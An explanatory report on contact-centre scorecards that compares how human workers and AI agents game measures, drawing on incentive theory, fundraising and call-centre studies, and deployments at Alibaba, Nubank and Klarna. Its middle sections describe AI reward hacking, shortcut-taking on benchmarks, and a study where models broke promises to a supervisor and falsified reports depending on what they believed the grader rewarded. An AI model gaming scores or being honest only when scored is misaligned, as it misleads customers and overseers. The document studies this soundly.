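B₁ and B₂ are how much a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. The C terms describe how quickly extra effort becomes a burden to the worker, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much unmeasured effort each extra unit of measured effort displaces. The numerator is therefore the value gained minus the value displaced. The denominator lowers the bonus further if the measure is noisy (σ²) and the worker dislikes risk (r).

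Suppose an extra minute of effort on speed is worth 1 to the centre but displaces 0.8 of a minute of careful explanation, which is also worth 1 a minute. The net gain is 0.2, so even if speed is measured perfectly, the bonus should be only a fifth of what it would be if speed were the whole job. If careful explanation is worth 1.25 a minute, the net gain is zero and the centre shouldn't reward speed at all. If effort on one task makes the other easier (C₁₂ is negative), the bonus should be larger than if speed were the whole job, because rewarding speed then improves both.

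Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a homeowner who can check whether a builder finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. If the job is worthless without these, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality. This result assumes that people willingly do some work without a bonus and, when they have nothing to gain either way, divide their effort as the employer asks.

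Contact centres try to measure courtesy, but a scorecard mostly captures its visible part, such as whether the human agent made an empathy statement. Attention to what the customer needs is much harder to score. If making empathy statements and paying attention compete for effort, the model predicts that higher stakes will produce more empathy statements and less attention.

### Hanging up on customers to rest

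Brown, Gans and colleagues (2005), in *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center*, analysed all the 1999 calls to a small telephone centre at an Israeli bank. From January to October, 7% of the calls that staff answered lasted under ten seconds. The manager discovered that human agents were hanging up on customers to get extra rest, and the centre took steps in October to stop it. In November and December the share was 2%. Staff answered roughly 30,000 calls a month, so if 2% is the normal level, agents had been hanging up on about 1,500 customers a month.

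After the correction, the average call lengthened from 185 to 200 seconds. A handle-time report would have shown the centre getting worse as its service improved. If the very short calls averaged five seconds, having fewer of them would account for about 10 of the 15 extra seconds. Brown and colleagues compared two periods at one centre, without a control centre, so the other 5 seconds may reflect longer ordinary calls or a different mix of customers.

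The manager found that the motive was rest, not pay. But Brown and colleagues add that human agents often hang up on customers when a pay scheme overemphasises short calls or the number of calls handled. Hanging up lowers average handle time and, if the customer rings back, adds another call to the total.

### Cheating when nobody seems to check

*Monitoring, Motivation and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) analysed an experiment on staff doing their normal jobs. A company with 16 sites raised money for charities by telephone and paid its callers a bonus for successful pledges. Callers could earn more by reporting pledges that nobody had made. To deter this, the company rang back a share of the donors. At the end of each week it told callers and supervisors which pledges had failed and deducted them from the callers' bonuses.

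Each call-back cost as much as the original call, so the company wanted to know how far it could cut them. At 12 sites it reduced them from 10% of pledges to 5%. At the other four it secretly raised them to 25% to better estimate the true rate of false pledges. It reported only some of the results, so callers there saw what they would have seen if the company had checked 0%, 2%, 5% or 10% of pledges. Neither they nor their supervisors knew about the experiment. Nagin and colleagues counted a pledge as suspicious if the number was disconnected, or if the person denied pledging or said they had only wanted information.

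There were about 2.1 suspicious pledges for every 100 that the company verified. When callers saw no checks, the figure was 3.1 points higher than when they saw checks on 25% of pledges. The differences at the rates in between were uneven, at 0.6 points higher for 2%, 1.9 for 5% and 0.2 for 10%. For each of a caller's suspicious pledges that the company caught but did not report in the first week, the caller made about 1.3 more in the second. Over all 14 weeks the effect was smaller, at about 0.5. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation for the extra suspicious pledges at the site with no visible checks, because pledges lost to donors changing their minds, which callers can't control, fell there.

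At the site with no visible checks, 23 of the 39 callers in the survey did not make more suspicious pledges in the second week. The other 16 did, but that count may overstate the response, because 9 of 27 callers also made more at the site where the visible rate stayed at 10%. Among callers who thought well of the company, each unreported suspicious pledge led to 0.9 more the following week, compared with 1.6 among the rest.

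Gaming distorts comparisons between colleagues because only some people cheat. After adjusting for differences such as hours and experience, Nagin and colleagues found that callers with one suspicious pledge in the week before the experiment earned about $41 a month (5%) more than callers with none. The likely cheats scored slightly higher as fundraisers on the company's own measure.

Callers had chosen where to work, so differences in staff between sites may explain some of the results. They also spoke to each donor once and had little connection with the charities. Human agents who identify with their employer may cheat less than these callers did.

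### Cheating under different pay contracts

In *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, Flory, Leibbrandt and List (2016) varied how workers were paid rather than how they were checked. They hired 81 people in Chicago for one shift each to phone possible donors to a charity, and the callers recorded more than 6,500 attempts. Each list had two strangers for every past donor, and callers were told to call everyone in order. Calls to strangers produced a pledge 0.6% of the time, compared with 7.1% for past donors, so skipping strangers was an easy way to get more pledges. The researchers later checked the phones to see which numbers the callers had dialled.

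The experiment's main comparison was between three contracts. Two of them paid a bonus to whichever of two paired callers raised more in pledges.

| Pay per hour | Callers | Skipped a stranger and recorded a false result | Left a skipped stranger for the next caller |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | 16 | 50% | 31% |
| $8, plus $8 for the better of the pair | 16 | 94% | 63% |
| $16, plus $8 for the better of the pair | 32 | 69% | 47% |

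The last column shows sabotage. A caller who skipped a stranger and marked the number "no answer" passed that unpromising number to a co-worker, who was also the caller's rival for the bonus under the two competitive contracts. The increase in cheating from 50% to 94% is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). The evidence on sabotage is weaker (p = 0.077), and the groups were small.

Callers also rarely used the most harmful tactic, which was to cross off past donors they had not called and so deprive their rival of the best prospects. They did this in only 0.6% of about 3,300 opportunities. Competition raised reported pledges by about 1.3 per caller (p = 0.094) but had no statistically significant effect on donations received.

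Half the callers on a flat wage also cheated, although they gained no money by it. Flory and colleagues suggest that people may want to look better than others, or may make mistakes. This result weakens the case for Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage, which works only if people with nothing to gain follow instructions. The third contract's higher basic wage, which the employer presented as an unexpected increase, reduced cheating from 94% to 69% (p = 0.052).

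### How AI agents come to exploit a scorecard

The pressure on an AI agent to score well comes from the people who build and sell it and from how they train it, rather than from a need for higher wages or rest.

Developers can unintentionally game a measure by choosing the version that scores best. Suppose a team writes 20 sets of instructions for an AI agent and keeps the one with the highest score. The versions' real quality varies with a standard deviation of 4 points. The points they earn from features that don't help customers, such as extra reassurance, vary independently by the same amount. If both follow a bell curve, the winner will on average score 10.6 points more than a typical version but be only 5.3 points better. If the points from unhelpful features vary twice as much, the winner will on average score 16.7 points more but be only 3.3 points better.

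These figures are made up, but the same effect occurs whenever someone picks the top scorer on an imperfect measure, including when managers promote staff by score. One promoted person handles only one person's calls, while the winning AI version may handle every conversation. The choice of measure also matters because improving one can worsen another, as happened with customer ratings and self-service at the digital bank Nubank.

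Training can optimise for a measure much more strongly than picking among 20 versions can. Developers often tune a language model with a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes reward hacking as what happens when answers earn a high predicted reward but are not correspondingly useful. Such answers may be repetitive, too long or exaggerated in style. This can happen even if the reward model was accurate on the answers used to build it, because training then produces answers of a different kind. A centre's scorecard could fail in the same way. Even if high scores went with good service on thousands of calls handled by people, that is weak evidence about an AI agent that developers have tuned to score highly.

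*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training language models, describes an AI agent trained on a reward closely resembling a weighted scorecard. The reward was a weighted sum of five measures: correctness, grounding (whether evidence supports the answer), cost, redundancy and the validity of the agent's actions. Around step 1,302 of training, accuracy was falling while the measures of behaviour and the total reward were still rising. The developers attribute this to each measure adding points independently, so the model could collect the easy points while getting more answers wrong.

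The illustrative scorecard has the same weakness, since it gives 80 to a courteous answer with an invented refund rule. Some bad answers would pass if a centre used it only for reviews, and developers could get more of them by training an AI agent on it. An automatic fail for invented rules would remove the incentive to make them up only if the reviewer could detect them.

Telling an AI agent not to exploit a measure may not stop it. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven AI agents machine-learning tasks containing optional shortcuts to a high score. Claude Opus 4.6 took shortcuts most often, at a rate of 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 least often, at 20.8%. Five of the seven agents had rates above 50%. Prompts that stressed valid results did not reliably reduce this. The rate fell when the datasets were larger, which the paper attributes to honest solutions being easier to find. Newer models have since replaced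 these, and finding shortcuts in data differs greatly from answering customers, so the rates don't carry over to contact centres.

A seller that charges for each resolved conversation also has a financial motive to game the measure, because it earns more when more conversations count as resolved, whether or not the customers got what they needed. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model fits the seller better than it fits the software, because the seller has limited staff time to divide between raising the count and solving difficult problems. If the seller also does the counting, it is in much the same position as the fundraisers who reported their own pledges.

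### When a model pursues what its grader rewards

In the examples so far, an AI agent need not know that anyone is scoring it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for what they call reward-seeking, in which a model forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and acts on them. In one transcript, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

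Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that seeks high scores from its grader behaves well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore taught models different things about the grader. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that a grader scores highly. They made two copies of each version and trained both on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leaders want honesty, while the other learned the reverse.

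Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool it needed to finish a programming task. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports how often the copies broke the promise.

| Version of the model | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

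The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 points to 78. Before reading any of the documents, the late version broke its promise nearly as often as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing. It became honest when it learned that honesty earned the reward. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports, showed a similar pattern. The researchers also planted beliefs about trivial coding-style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. Here too, later versions favored the grader over users and developers more than earlier ones did, but their behavior changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

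This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on what it thinks its grader rewards. But it comes from a single training run, which used mostly short programming tasks and included no safety training. Companies normally add safety training before releasing a model, so AI customer-service agents may be less prone to this. Højmark and colleagues doubt that such training will always work, because it may teach a reward-seeking model only what the new grader rewards.

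An AI agent might admit uncertainty to customers because it expects the scorecard to reward candour, and stop once it believes that nobody is scoring the conversation. Its scores would look the same as those of an agent that was candid for the customer's sake. A centre could test for this crudely by telling the agent in its instructions that the scorecard rewards something else, and checking whether its candour falls. Steady candour would not rule out the problem, because a capable model may recognise such an instruction as a test.

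### One measure, gamed in different ways

The table shows how gaming of the same measure might differ between human and AI agents.

| Measure | What a human agent might do | What tuning for the score might produce in an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Handle time | Hang up on customers | Replies that end the conversation early |
| Issue resolved | Close the case and let the customer open another | A habit of declaring problems solved |
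| Empathy statement | Recite the same sentence on every call | A reassuring sentence in every reply |
| Customer rating | Ask only contented customers for a rating | Pleasant answers that leave out unwelcome rules |
| Transfers | Keep a caller who needs a specialist | Obstacles between the customer and a human agent |

Only the hang-ups come from the studies above. The other entries are inferences, though two similar ideas appear in the example sentences of *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a paper on shortcut reasoning inside language models. One is to close tickets without fixing the problem, so that they reopen as new ones. The other is to put people in a positive frame of mind before a satisfaction survey. These sentences illustrate a kind of reasoning and don't record what an AI agent did.

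The remedies also differ between workers and AI agents. More visible checking deterred some of the fundraisers, and those who thought well of their employer took less advantage when it was absent. For an AI agent, the centre has to change what developers select and train for. In all three studies of people, the gaming was found through records separate from the measure staff were trying to improve: the length of each call, call-backs to donors, and the numbers dialled. A centre can use similar records for an AI agent, such as whether a promised refund reached the customer. It should withhold some of these checks from the developers, because a check becomes less informative once they tune the AI agent to pass it.

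Holmstrom and Milgrom also concluded that an employer dividing many tasks between two workers should give the easily measured tasks to one and the rest to the other, and attach stronger incentives to the first job. A centre that gives routine contacts to an AI agent and leaves the difficult ones to its staff makes a similar division, if the difficult contacts are also the hardest to score. In that case, scores should count for less in human agents' pay as routine work moves to the AI agent, even if both still share a scorecard.

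## Live services that measured human and AI agents on the same scale

In 2024 the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba gave some routine customer chats to an AI agent and left the rest to people, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests. It first tested this in a randomised experiment and recorded the same measures for human and AI agents. The experiment therefore allows a comparison on similar chats, which most companies' published figures do not.

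### How Alibaba ran the experiment

Human agents on Taobao, Alibaba's main online marketplace, are remote gig workers who answer customers by chat and follow set procedures for common problems. In May 2024, Alibaba built an AI agent that follows the same procedures. It handled only standard issues, many of them about payments. A human agent supervised each of its chats and could take over.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed a trial that Alibaba ran from 15 to 31 August 2024. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 human agents to supervise the AI agent while handling all other chats themselves. Another 345 handled every chat without the AI agent. The data cover all 647 human agents and 680,676 chats, including those from two weeks of ordinary work before the trial.

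Alibaba labelled chats as suitable or unsuitable for the AI agent in both groups, so the researchers could compare like with like. Only 5.8% were suitable. For each chat they recorded how long it lasted, the customer's rating from 1 to 5, and whether the customer came back about the same issue within seven days. They estimated the AI agent's effect on each measure as

effect = (change in the group with the AI agent) − (change in the group without it)

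Each change is measured from the two weeks before the trial to the trial itself. For example, if ratings fell by 0.3 in the first group and rose by 0.1 in the second, the effect would be −0.4. Subtracting the second group's change from the first's removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a busy week.

### Speed, ratings and repeat contacts

| Chats | Duration | Customer rating | Repeat contacts |
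|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable for the AI agent | 15.5% shorter | 0.412 lower | No detectable change |
| Of these, finished by the AI agent alone | 48% shorter | 0.858 lower | No detectable change |
| Unsuitable, so handled by people in both groups | 1.8% shorter | 0.091 higher | No detectable change |
| All chats | 3.1% shorter | No detectable change | No detectable change |

Wang and colleagues give the first two changes in duration as 16.8% and 64.6%. These are differences in the logarithm of duration, which are close to ordinary percentages only when small, so the table shows the equivalent percentage changes.

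The AI agent finished chats faster, human agents got higher ratings, and repeat contacts were about equal. If a centre combines these measures into one score, the weights it chooses therefore determine which scores higher. On a chat of average length, the AI agent working alone would save about 220 seconds, or 0.54 of a standard deviation, but its rating was 0.48 of a standard deviation lower. With equal weights, the AI agent would score slightly higher, and a small shift of weight towards ratings would put human agents ahead.

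Duration fairly measures how long customers spend in the chat, but it understates how fast a human agent works. Taobao's human agents handled about three chats at once. In an average chat of 462 seconds, they spent 248 seconds in that customer's window and most of the rest on other chats. Human agents' chats therefore last longer partly because the company gives them several customers at a time.

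Only 17% of chats were rated. The response rate stayed similar in both groups, which is reassuring, but the kinds of customers who responded could still have differed. Ratings averaged 3.57 with a standard deviation of 1.77, which is near the maximum possible for that average, so most customers who responded must have given a very high or very low score. If everyone had given 1 or 5, a fall of 0.858 would mean that about 21 in every 100 customers gave 1 instead of 5.

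Repeat contacts may have risen slightly. For suitable chats, the estimated rise was 2.3 percentage points using daily averages, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to 5.2, a range that includes no change. Using hourly averages, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant. The AI agent may therefore have resolved slightly fewer problems than people did. Customers came back within a week after 43% of all chats, so the standard it had to meet was also low.

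Wang and colleagues suggest that customers rated the AI agent lower because of its communication style, since it seemed to resolve as many issues as human agents did. That is plausible, but customers may also have rated it lower because they suspected they were talking to a machine, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

The third row of the table covers chats the AI agent never touched. Human agents who had the AI's help with other chats switched away from these less often, and their customers gave slightly higher ratings. Untouched chats made up 94% of the total, so the small gain offset the large loss on the rest (0.942 × 0.091 − 0.058 × 0.412 is about +0.06). A manager who looked only at the overall average would not notice that some customers had become much less satisfied. A higher rating would not prove that a human agent had become more skilled, because a lighter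 load could also raise it. The earlier case-mix example had the opposite result.

### When a human agent takes over

Taobao's AI agent finished about a third of its chats without help. Software monitored the rest and passed a chat to the supervising human agent when the customer wanted something the AI agent couldn't do (a technical escalation) or sounded frustrated or doubtful (an emotional escalation). Human agents could also take over on their own initiative.

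To compare outcomes, the researchers paired 11,069 of the AI agent's chats with chats that human agents in the other group had handled from start to finish. They matched the chats on 12 variables, including the issue, the tone of the customer's first message and the human agent's past record.

| How the chat went | Share of chats | Duration | Customer rating | Repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
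| AI agent finished alone | 35.0% | 48% shorter | 0.858 lower | No detectable difference |
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | 21% longer | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | 50% longer | 0.928 lower | 6.0 points higher |
| Human agent stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | 10% longer | 0.524 lower | 3.2 points lower (p < 0.1) |

Weighting each rating difference by its share of chats gives an average loss of about 0.45, close to the 0.412 in the randomised comparison. About two-thirds of that loss comes from chats that the AI agent finished alone. These apparent successes lowered the average rating more than the visible failures did, because they were four times as common as emotional escalations and the loss on each was nearly as large.

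These subgroup results are weaker evidence than the main comparison, because Alibaba did not randomly decide which chats would go wrong. The customers in the emotional escalations had become frustrated, while many in the matched human chats stayed calm. Matching on the first message can't remove this difference, so part of the 0.928 may reflect which customers were in the group. The bias probably runs the other way for chats that the AI agent finished alone, because the software had detected no trouble in them, yet their ratings were still much lower. The samples are also small. The result for emotional escalations is based on 446 ratings, including those for the matched chats.

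The researchers then used an LLM judge to grade only the messages that human agents wrote after taking over. Its grades agreed closely with those of two research assistants (kappa of 0.86 or more on each item). Human agents sent an average of 8.9 messages after emotional escalations and 10.0 after technical ones. The judge rated them proactive in 44% of the emotional chats and 58% of the technical ones, and rated their solutions as less specific in the emotional chats. Their empathy grades were almost the same, at 1.71 and 1.73 out of 3.

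A scorecard that rated empathy but not proactivity would therefore have missed the drop in effort. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they expect their actions to make no difference. Agents who take over late may also have less left to do, which would explain some of the missing messages but not the vaguer solutions.

Pay may also have affected how much effort human agents put into chats they took over from the AI agent. Alibaba paid human agents per chat and multiplied the payment by a quality bonus, but Wang and colleagues describe that bonus only for chats unsuitable for the AI agent. For suitable chats, they mention only payment by volume. If human agents earned the same for a chat they took over whether or not it went well, they had more reason to concentrate on their other chats. Pay cannot explain why they made less effort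 after emotional escalations than after technical ones, since both paid the same.

### Whose score a rescued chat should count towards

A centre that compares human and AI agents has to decide which one gets the rating when both have answered the customer, and the choice greatly affects the result. These figures come from applying two possible rules to the matched Taobao chats.

| Rule | AI agent's rating gap | Human agents' rating gap on rescued chats |
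|---|---|---|
| The chat counts towards whoever finishes it | −0.86 | −0.23 |
| The chat counts towards whoever starts it | −0.45 | Not counted |

The first rule penalises human agents for the AI agent's failures. They lose 0.23 points on average, and 0.93 for emotional escalations. The rule also discourages them from stepping in. When a human agent took over unprompted, the chat was 10% longer and its rating 0.52 lower than for a comparable chat of their own, although the customer may have been less likely to come back with the same problem. If the human agent had let the AI agent finish, the low rating would have gone to the AI agent.

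The second rule halves the AI agent's gap because human agents rescue many of its chats, and the rule credits that work to the AI agent instead of the human agents.

Scoring each participant on their own part of the conversation is fairer, as the researchers did when they graded only what human agents wrote after a takeover. The human agent's handle time should also exclude the time before the takeover. Separate scoring works for lines that a reviewer grades, but not for a customer rating, which covers the whole experience. A centre can use that rating to judge the service without assigning it to either agent.

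The centre could also treat rescues as a separate kind of work. In Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, suggests that people who specialise in helping frustrated customers should get extra training, incentives and recognition. A centre that followed this advice would compare rescues only with other rescues, because comparing them with ordinary chats penalises agents who accept the harder job.

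Lu also says that companies are far from being able to automate customer service completely. Alibaba's trial is weak evidence for that today, because it tested a system built in May 2024 and language models have improved greatly since. The gaps it measured may have changed in size. But dividing credit will remain a problem as long as people take over some of an AI agent's chats, and it also affects more recent figures from Brazil.

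### Nubank's AI agents and its expert staff

Nubank is a digital bank with more than 100 million users. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes five AI agents that the bank has deployed, each for one kind of request. After a contact, the bank asks customers how likely they are to recommend it. Their answers produce a net promoter score, usually the percentage of enthusiastic customers minus the percentage of unhappy ones. A gap of 10 points could mean that 5 customers in 100 had moved from enthusiastic to unhappy.

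| Kind of request | Rating gain over the earlier version | Change in self-service rate | Rating gap to expert human agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card management | +38.3 | +4.8 | −1.1 |
| Product explanation | +12.3 | −1.5 | −6.2 |
| Credit limits | +4.5 | +7.5 | −7.1 |
| Card delivery | +37 | +29 | −10 |
| Debt management | +40 | +2.9 | −23.6 |

People rated the AI agents below the expert staff in every domain, but only slightly below in card management. The gap was largest in debt management, where the AI agent has to compare repayment plans and talk with customers who are behind on a loan. A single figure for how AI agents compare with people would be misleading, since even at one bank they ranged from nearly equal to far behind.

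The first two columns come from experiments in which Nubank compared versions of its automated service. For the last column, the bank instead measured the ratings of AI agents and human experts separately, each on the contacts they handled. An AI agent passes a conversation to a person when the request falls outside its instructions, it can't retrieve the data, or its confidence in the answer is low. Human experts therefore receive more of the hard cases, and some of those customers have already had an unsuccessful conversation. On equally hard cases, the AI agents would probably be further behind than the table suggests.

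Gupta and colleagues say that a company can usually raise its AI agent's rating by accepting a lower self-service rate, for example by passing hard cases and frustrated customers straight to people. The rating then rises only because the agent keeps easier cases and calmer customers. Nubank added frustration detection and earlier escalation to its card-delivery agent, but this can't account for most of that agent's gain, because its self-service rate rose by 29 points at the same time. The agent could also do more, such as order a replacement card, whereas the first version could only look up general information or transfer the customer.

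A centre should therefore read the two measures together. A higher rating is better evidence of improvement when the self-service rate has also held steady or risen. Both measures can still be misleading if many customers give up, because those customers do not escalate and may not answer the survey.

### How well Nubank's automated judges performed

Nubank used LLM judges to test new versions of its card-delivery agent before releasing them. Three of the bank's analysts first graded past conversations on each line of the rubric and settled disagreements by majority vote. A model then graded the same conversations, first with short handwritten instructions and later with longer ones that an optimisation program had written. The program used a stronger model to revise the instructions over about 500 rounds, based on the judge's mistakes and the analysts' explanations.

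| Line | Always giving the more common answer | Short instructions | Optimised instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to reissue a card | 51% | 78% | 82% |
| Collecting address details | 78% | 69% | 89% |
| Checking delivery data | 57% | 58% | 73% |
| Conciseness | 51% | 74% | 77% |

The figures show how often the judge agreed with the analysts on conversations held back for testing. Even with the best instructions, the judge disagreed with the analysts on between 11% and 27% of them. Nubank had only 90 graded conversations for the address line and held back 30% of them, so the gain from 78% to 89% amounts to about three conversations. Gupta and colleagues give no accuracy figure for a fifth line, which covered whether the resolution was complete and is the closest of the five to what customers want.

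The optimised instructions also made different models agree with each other more. On the card-reissue line, kappa between GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, GPT-4.1-mini, rose from 0 to 0.745, and the highest agreement between any two models was 0.950. The judge agreed less with the analysts. Its 82% agreement with them, on a line where about half the conversations pass, is equivalent to a kappa of about 0.64. The researchers take the agreement between models as a sign that the instructions are clear, but models can also agree because they make the same mistakes.

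Across 11 versions of the card-delivery agent, those that failed fewer of the judges' checks tended to get better ratings from customers. The two best versions cut failures by about 20 to 25 percentage points and raised ratings by as much as 37. Some centres in COPC's survey never checked for a link between grades and customers' opinions.

The correlation could hold even if some lines measure things customers don't value. The versions also differed in what they could do, and an agent that can replace a lost card will probably do better with both judges and customers. When Nubank changed the underlying model from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the new version was more verbose and failed the conciseness line more often, but its results with customers improved.

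The relationship also varied between domains. In debt management, failures on the judges' checks fell by only 3.5 points while the rating rose by 40. In credit limits, failures on the empathy line fell by 11 points and failures to use the customer's account details fell by 15, but the rating rose by only 4.5. A centre can't assume that a 10-point improvement on one scorecard matters as much to customers as the same improvement on another.

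Nubank's judges graded only the AI agents, so they don't put AI agents and human experts on a common scorecard. Their instructions do include a practical way to score chats that a human rescued. The judge for the address line ignores messages from human agents and fails the AI agent if it relied on a person to collect the details. The AI agent can therefore fail even when the conversation ends well for the customer.

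### Klarna's claims of parity

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, has made the best-known claim that an AI agent equals human agents. OpenAI's *Klarna*, a page by the supplier of the underlying model, lists the results for the first month of use in 2024:

- 2.3 million conversations, or two-thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats
- customer satisfaction "on par with human agents"
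- a 25% drop in repeat inquiries
- problems resolved in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 minutes previously
- the work of 700 full-time human agents

These are the same three kinds of measure that Alibaba used, and Klarna's AI agent ties or wins on all of them. But the page doesn't describe how Klarna chose the chats for comparison, how many customers gave a rating or how long it waited for a repeat inquiry, so equal satisfaction may only mean that the AI agent handled easier cases.

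The fall from 11 minutes to 2 at Klarna does not show that the AI agent did the same work more than five times as fast. If 700 people each work 160 hours a month, they work 112,000 hours in total, or about 2.9 minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations. The previous 11 minutes therefore can't be the time a person would have spent working on each one. Human agents may have handled several chats at once, as they do at Taobao, or the AI agent may have received the shorter ones.

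In May 2025 Klarna began recruiting people again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight in organising its service, and that "what you end up having is lower quality". *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that the new scheme started with two freelance human agents. A spokesperson told Ivanova that the company was "very much still AI-first". In September, Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had "over indexed" on using AI to cut costs and had spent six months correcting this, according to Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025).

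Some later accounts exaggerate the reversal. Tuck School of Business says that Klarna scaled down its AI system. But according to the trade news site Customer Experience Dive, Klarna said in November 2025 that the AI agent was doing the work of 853 people, up from 700 at the start of the year. Klarna also repeated that satisfaction with the AI agent was on a par with satisfaction with human agents. In May, the same month as the remark about lower quality, it had told investors that satisfaction had not dropped after it introduced the AI agent.

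Both statements could be true. Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that many of Klarna's questions are simple and repetitive and suit an AI agent, while customers with complicated questions complained of generic answers. An AI agent could then earn good ratings on the simple chats while service got worse for customers with harder questions. The technology writer Gergely Orosz tested Klarna's AI agent in 2024 and found that it recited the company's documents accurately and quickly passed him to a person, according to Ivanova. An AI agent that behaves like this would have mostly easy chats on its own record.

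Some of the figures also appear to be old. In May 2025 a Klarna spokesperson said that the AI agent had improved response times by 82% and reduced repeat issues by 25%. The 82% matches a drop from 11 minutes to 2, and the 25% is the figure from the first month. Either performance had barely changed in more than a year, or the company was repeating its launch results.

The financial figures are more informative, though they measure the whole operation. Customer Experience Dive reported in May 2025 that Klarna's customer-service cost per transaction had fallen from $0.32 to $0.19 in two years. The AI agent can't account for the whole saving, because about half of that period came before its first full year. Six months later, quarterly spending on customer service and operations was $50 million, up 19% from $42 million a year earlier, while the number of active users had grown by 32%.

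Klarna's reports are good evidence that a large company can leave most of its chats to an AI agent for well over a year and keep growing. They cover a longer period than Alibaba's 17-day experiment, so they can show slower effects. Leggett, for example, says that Klarna lost experienced staff who knew how the company worked, which would probably not affect ratings in the first few weeks. But none of the reports compares AI and human agents on similar chats, so they can't show how the same customers would have fared with a person. Klarna could test this by sending a random share of the AI agent's simple chats to human agents and publishing the ratings, response rates and repeat contacts for both.

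### What counts as a resolution when a seller charges for it

A company that buys an AI agent may pay for each conversation the agent resolves, so the contract has to define a resolution. The easiest definition counts every conversation that ends without an escalation or a request for more help. Like the self-service rate, this count includes customers who have given up, so the buyer would pay for those conversations too.

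The Taobao figures show how much the definition could affect a bill. During the trial, the AI agent finished 3,966 chats without an escalation. If those customers came back as often as Taobao's customers in general, about 1,700 of them contacted the company again within a week about the same problem. Under a contract that counted every chat without an escalation, the bill would cover all 3,966. Excluding repeat contacts would reduce that to about 2,260. The first bill would be about 75% larger for the same service.

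Under either definition, the seller would earn nothing from a chat that a person finishes, so it has a reason to make handovers difficult. At Taobao, however, handing technical problems to people kept ratings level with those of fully human chats. A buyer could reduce the conflict by paying a smaller fee for prompt and appropriate handovers, and by paying for resolutions only after the period for repeat contacts has ended.

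Repeat contacts are also an imperfect test. Some customers return because a refund is late, even though the AI agent explained the process correctly, and others lose patience with the company and never return. Checking a random sample of paid resolutions against the buyer's own records would catch some of these cases.

### An airline's liability for its chatbot

In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a Canadian case, the airline's chatbot told a customer about a refund policy that did not exist. Ivanova recounts that Air Canada argued it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's actions, but lost and had to pay the customer. The case shows that a company can be liable for a chatbot's wrong answer, which supports holding human and AI agents to the same standard of accuracy. A single case can't show how often chatbots invent policies or whether human agents do so less often.

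None of Alibaba's three measures would reliably catch such an error, because the customer may be content until the company refuses the refund, which could happen well after the seven-day period for repeat contacts.

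## Experiments on how people rate the same behaviour from a human and from an AI

Taobao's customers rated Alibaba's AI agent lower than human agents, perhaps because of how it wrote and perhaps because they suspected a machine. An experiment can separate these explanations by keeping the words the same and changing who people think wrote them. To test a scorecard line fully, researchers need four groups: a human agent who shows the behaviour, a human agent who doesn't, and the same pair for an AI agent. As far as customers are concerned, the line treats both kinds of agent alike if

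(rating with the behaviour − rating without it) for human agents = the same difference for AI agents

If a friendly remark raises a human agent's rating by half a point but doesn't change an AI agent's, a scorecard that gives both 5 points for the remark credits the AI agent for something its customers don't value. Detecting this difference requires ratings of human and AI agents, each with and without the remark. Few experiments include all four groups, so it is worth checking which comparison each one allows.

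Two older experiments measured how people react when they learn that a caller is a chatbot. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that did not disclose their identity sold as effectively as proficient workers, but disclosure before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7%. In a later experiment with 11,000 truck drivers, *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan found that disclosure at the start of a call lowered the chance of a response by only about 11%. Filler words and interjections improved the results even when the chatbot disclosed its identity. In both experiments the company made the call, and the sales calls were tightly structured, so neither figure predicts how customers will react to a current AI agent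 that answers their questions. The gap between the figures does suggest that the penalty for being a machine varies.

### Small talk and cheerfulness

Many scorecards give points for rapport, and small talk is an obvious way to earn them. Dharmaputri, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), in *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward*, tested small talk by AI agents in four experiments. In the first two, people imagined asking about a late order and read a prewritten chat. In one version, the AI agent spent six exchanges on the flu season before asking what the customer needed, and in the other it asked straight away. In the third experiment, participants used a website that suggests gifts and decided how many of the points they had earned to give to the AI agent. They believed each point was worth $0.20.

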